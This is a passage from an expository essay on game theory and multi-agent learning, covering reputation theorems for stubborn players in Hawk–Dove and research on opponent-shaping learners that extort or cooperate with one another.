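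The proof works by counting how many times a probability can double. Suppose the owner and intruder now choose at the same time. The intruder challenges only if it thinks the owner is no more than 50% likely to play Hawk. A stubborn owner is certain to play Hawk, so if the owner does play it, Bayes' rule implies that the probability that the owner is stubborn at least doubles. Starting from one in 1,000, this probability can double nine times, to 51%, but a tenth doubling would take it past 100%. An owner that always plays Hawk therefore faces at most nine challenges, whatever else the intruders believe about it.

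In the worst case, all nine come at the start. If each contest counts δ times as much as the one before, the owner's weighted average payoff is then at least 3δ⁹ − 1, which is 0.89 for δ = 0.95 and 1.74 for δ = 0.99. In equilibrium the owner must do at least this well, because it could play Hawk throughout. The intruders only have to expect the owner to play Hawk; they need not be convinced that it is stubborn.

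The theorem requires each new intruder to know how its predecessors fared. A later extension by the same economists allows this record to be noisy but still requires one. If intruders learn only from their own contests, the owner has to teach each of them separately. When intruders move first, the record also has gaps, because those that stay away never see whether the owner would have fought. Levine and Fudenberg modify the theorem for such games. In the chain-store game these gaps don't hurt the owner, because an unchallenged owner already has the prize.

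Intruders must also respond to what they observe. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* describes a learner that did not. DUOS, a learning rule developed only on the prisoner's dilemma, faced M-FOS in a Chicken tournament. M-FOS had trained only against naive learners and kept going straight. DUOS did not give way, so the two mostly crashed, and DUOS averaged 0.11 per round when yielding would have given it nearly 1. A version of DUOS trained on Chicken did yield, and it scored 0.98 against M-FOS.

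But the yielding version was much easier to exploit. When the researchers trained a new opponent against each version, the opponent earned 0.89 more per round than tit-for-tat would have against the version that yielded, but only 0.02 more against the one that stood firm. Standing firm protected DUOS from an opponent that could still adapt, but hurt it against one whose strategy was already fixed.

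A reputation for fighting should also last longer than many other reputations. Wolitzky describes a result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson for games in which opponents see only noisy signals of a long-lived player's actions. The player's reputation eventually fades if it would gain, in any single round, by departing from the behaviour it is known for. A restaurant known for good food, for example, can save money on one night's ingredients, but over time such lapses wear away its reputation. The result does not apply to an owner, because once intruders yield, Hawk is also its best choice in the current contest.

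### The same theorem serves the intruder

The proof does not depend on which player is the owner, so the same counting argument applies to a long-lived intruder that visits a series of owners, each of whom knows how it treated the earlier ones. If the owners think there is one chance in 1,000 that the intruder is stubborn, they will resist it at most nine times in total, and after that it takes the prize in every contest.

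The theorem therefore favours whichever side is patient and has a public record. An owner that holds one site for years while different intruders pass through is well placed to build such a record, and so is an intruder that challenges one owner after another in a neighbourhood where owners watch each other's contests.

If the opponent is patient too, a reputation is usually worth less. As Wolitzky explains, a patient opponent may suspect that the other side will behave predictably only until it gets its way, and then do something worse. In Hawk–Dove, a player can do nothing worse than always fight, which already holds its opponent to 0, the lowest payoff that can be forced on it. Atakan and Ekmekci (2008), in *Reputation with Long Run Players*, call such games ones of strictly conflicting interests. They proved that in these games a patient player that might be stubborn can secure almost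 its full commitment payoff even against an equally patient opponent, as long as the opponent is certainly not stubborn and other kinds of stubbornness are unlikely. The result applies to a patient intruder as well as to a patient owner.

When either side might be stubborn, Atakan and Ekmekci found that play comes to resemble a war of attrition, in which both sides fight until one gives in and the winner keeps the prize from then on. In the running example, each side gets 1 less per contest while fighting than it would by yielding, and the winner gets 2 in every later contest. With a discount factor of 0.95, each side is just willing to continue if the other has about a 2.6% chance of giving in at each contest. If both sides have equal reputations, the war lasts about 20 contests on average. Each side's expected payoff is 0, the same as if it had yielded at the start, because the expected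 losses from fighting cancel the expected gains from winning.

### The head start of a settled rule

The theorems treat the two roles alike, but learners rarely start from equal positions. The following calculation uses the running example and the same naive learner as the long-horizon calculation. One player commits to Hawk and the other learns. The table gives the committed player's payoffs, which are the same whether it is the owner or the intruder:

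| Learner starts by playing Hawk | First contest | Total after 10 contests | Total after 36 contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 1.85 | 18.8 | 68.8 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 11.9 | 59.0 |
| 80% | −0.40 | 2.7 | 46.5 |
| 95% | −0.85 | −8.0 | 0.6 |

If an intruder challenges half the time, an owner that fights earns 0.5 in the first contest, the same as if it yielded. It then earns more as the intruder learns to stay away. Even if the intruder starts by challenging 80% of the time, the owner's losses last only about four contests. An intruder that attacks a settled owner (bottom row) breaks even only after about 36 contests.

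A learner therefore loses much less by defending a resource that is only partly contested than by attacking a settled owner. This advantage comes from habit, not from ownership itself. In a population that has settled on the reversed convention, intruders nearly always fight, so the bottom row applies to an owner that wants to keep its territory. The advantage goes to whichever rule the learners acquired first, unless an attacker is patient enough to bear the early losses.

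The table assumes a naive learner, so it offers no way out when a far-sighted owner and a far-sighted attacker both keep fighting.

### How shapers can teach each other to cooperate

Mutual shaping does not always end in deadlock. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explain how it can lead to cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation paid each of their agents 1 and mutual defection 0. A lone defector received 2 and its victim −1. Their account has three steps:

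1. A shaper that practises against naive learners learns to extort them, even if it starts out always defecting.
2. When two such extortioners meet and continue to learn, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more, and both become cooperative.
3. In a mixed group of shapers and naive learners, both pressures operate at once and the shapers end up cooperating. In a group of shapers alone, they remain stuck in mutual defection.

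Shapers need naive learners in the group because a shaper can discover that conditional cooperation changes another agent's behaviour only if it can observe that agent learning. Other shapers' policies change too slowly for it to observe, so against them it has no reason to stop defecting. This also explains why Lu and colleagues got M-FOS agents to cooperate by moving them gradually from naive opponents to each other.

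Meulemans and colleagues apply the same idea to LOLA. When LOLA looks only a few steps ahead, its predicted opponent stays close to the real one, so LOLA both shapes a learner and responds to a fellow shaper. When it looks many steps ahead, the predicted opponent moves too far from the real one, and LOLA only shapes. Pairs of LOLA learners with a long look-ahead earned little because each tried to extort the other.

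Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without designating any agent as a naive learner or a shaper. Their agents were neural networks with a memory of the whole 100-round game. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, drawn at random, that responded only to the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they had.

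To do well against so many strategies, an agent had to work out during the game what it was facing and adapt. Weis and colleagues tested each stage separately. Agents that had practised only on the fixed strategies learned to find a good reply within a single game. The researchers then froze one of these agents and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its readiness to adapt. When two extortioners kept learning against each other, both moved towards cooperation. Each agent therefore adapts quickly within a game and learns to shape others more slowly, over many games.

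Two changes to the training each led the agents to defect instead of cooperate. Without the fixed strategies, the agents had no need to adapt within a game. When Weis and colleagues told them at the start who their opponent was, they no longer had to infer it. Agents have no reason to shape an opponent that cannot adapt during a game.

The evidence is good but not uniform. The full mixed training led to cooperation with both learning algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried. In the separate test with two extortioners, some pairs using the simpler algorithm cooperated at first but later went back to defecting. DUOS rebuilt the 2024 method from its published description. Its version shaped naive learners as expected but did not reproduce the cooperation in mixed groups.

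These results all concern the prisoner's dilemma, and the mechanism does not carry over directly to Hawk–Dove. In the prisoner's dilemma, both extortioners push towards the same outcome, and one side's cooperation does not remove the other's reason to cooperate. In Hawk–Dove, the strongest extortion is to fight every time. When both players do this, each has good reason to yield, but only until the other does. Once the intruder backs down, the owner's best choice is to keep fighting. If the pressure resolves at all, it is likely to produce a winner and a loser, as it does between naive learners.

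### Sharing or ownership

If shapers find a peaceful arrangement in Hawk–Dove, they might share every prize instead of respecting ownership. In the running example, each player averages 1 per contest under either arrangement if the players alternate between the roles, so we cannot predict from the payoffs alone which arrangement they will choose.

In the published games of Chicken, players often earn more when both swerve than when they take turns going straight. In the 2026 tournament, two drivers who swerve get 3 each, while two who take turns average 2.5. A variant of DUOS that practised only against itself learned to swerve in nearly every round. The researchers had also rewarded both copies with the average of their payoffs, which removed the conflict over who yields. Hutter's transparent agents sometimes settled on mutual swerving, and they also earned more that way than by taking turns.

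Sharing is harder to sustain than ownership because each agent can gain immediately by playing Hawk, so naive learners without memory drift away from sharing. Hutter observed a similar decline in the prisoner's dilemma, where naive learners that started out cooperating began to defect after a few hundred steps, while LOLA learners were still cooperating after 1,000.

Like naive learners, some shapers would leave a settled ownership convention alone. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) proved in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* that their shaping term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium. The term therefore does not push agents away from the ownership convention if they already follow it, or from the reversed convention. The theorem does not establish which arrangement agents will reach if they start without a convention.

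A single agent may be able to make peace worthwhile for both sides. In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (2025), McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues trained an agent, called an enforcer, to make both players' long-run payoffs equal whatever the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the enforcer practised against 100 random opponents in succession and learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. A selfish opponent can then raise its own payoff only by raising the enforcer's equally, so its interests no longer conflict with the enforcer's. The enforcer only has to keep to its strategy while the opponent looks for a better one.

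McAvoy and colleagues chose fairness partly because two extortioners end up defecting against each other. This can be reconciled with the account in which mutual extortion leads to cooperation, provided that McAvoy's extortioners keep fixed strategies while those that Meulemans and Weis studied change theirs in response to each other.

The examples in the 2025 paper are prisoner's dilemmas and related games of giving. In Hawk–Dove, players with equal payoffs can each earn at most 1 per contest on average, as with tit-for-tat, and they earn that much only if they never fight. They can do this by sharing or by following an ownership convention in which each is the owner equally often. An enforcer therefore rules out fighting but doesn't determine whether the players share or follow the convention.

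If one player is always the owner, the ownership convention gives that player 2 and the intruder 0. An enforcer in the intruder's role would not accept this split and would push for sharing, which would halve the owner's payoff. Enforced fairness is therefore compatible with ownership only where roles rotate.

One game in the study by Meulemans and colleagues comes closer to a dispute over who gives way. Two players pick apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a river, and each would rather the other did the cleaning. A player can also briefly freeze its opponent with a zap. Shapers made naive learners do most of the cleaning. When shapers trained with other shapers in the group, they divided the work more evenly than agents using earlier methods, and zapped each other less. They did not assign the cleaning to one side, but it is a job that two players can share.

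### When the prize cannot be divided

Some resources, such as a nest hole or a narrow bridge, can be used by only one side at a time. Suppose two Doves get nothing in such a contest, because each waits for the other until the opportunity passes. The other payoffs are the same as in the running example. Without a cue, each side plays Hawk two-thirds of the time at equilibrium and gets an average payoff of 0.

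Goodwill alone would not help much. Two players who cannot tell their roles apart and choose independently do best by each playing Hawk one time in three, which gives them an average of 1/3 each. With the ownership cue, one plays Hawk and the other Dove every time, and they average 1 each if they are owners equally often. For self-interested players, the cue raises the average from 0 to 1 here, but only from 0.5 to 1 when the prize is divisible. Two players who meet repeatedly could use their history to take turns, but strangers who meet once need a cue that both can already see.

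A cue can also help when both sides are patient and either might be stubborn. In the running example, if everyone thinks that one owner in 100 is stubborn but only one intruder in 1,000, the war of attrition that Atakan and Ekmekci describe begins with a 90% chance that the intruder gives in at once. The owner averages 1.8 and the intruder 0, so an agent equally likely to be either expects 0.9. With equal reputations, the agent would expect nothing, because the war of attrition would use up the whole prize.

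Only the ratio between the two beliefs affects this result. It holds even if stubborn agents are extremely rare, as long as both sides agree that they are more common among owners. If both sides expected more stubbornness from intruders, the intruder would get the prize by the same calculation. If each side expected the other to back down, a cue would not prevent the war.
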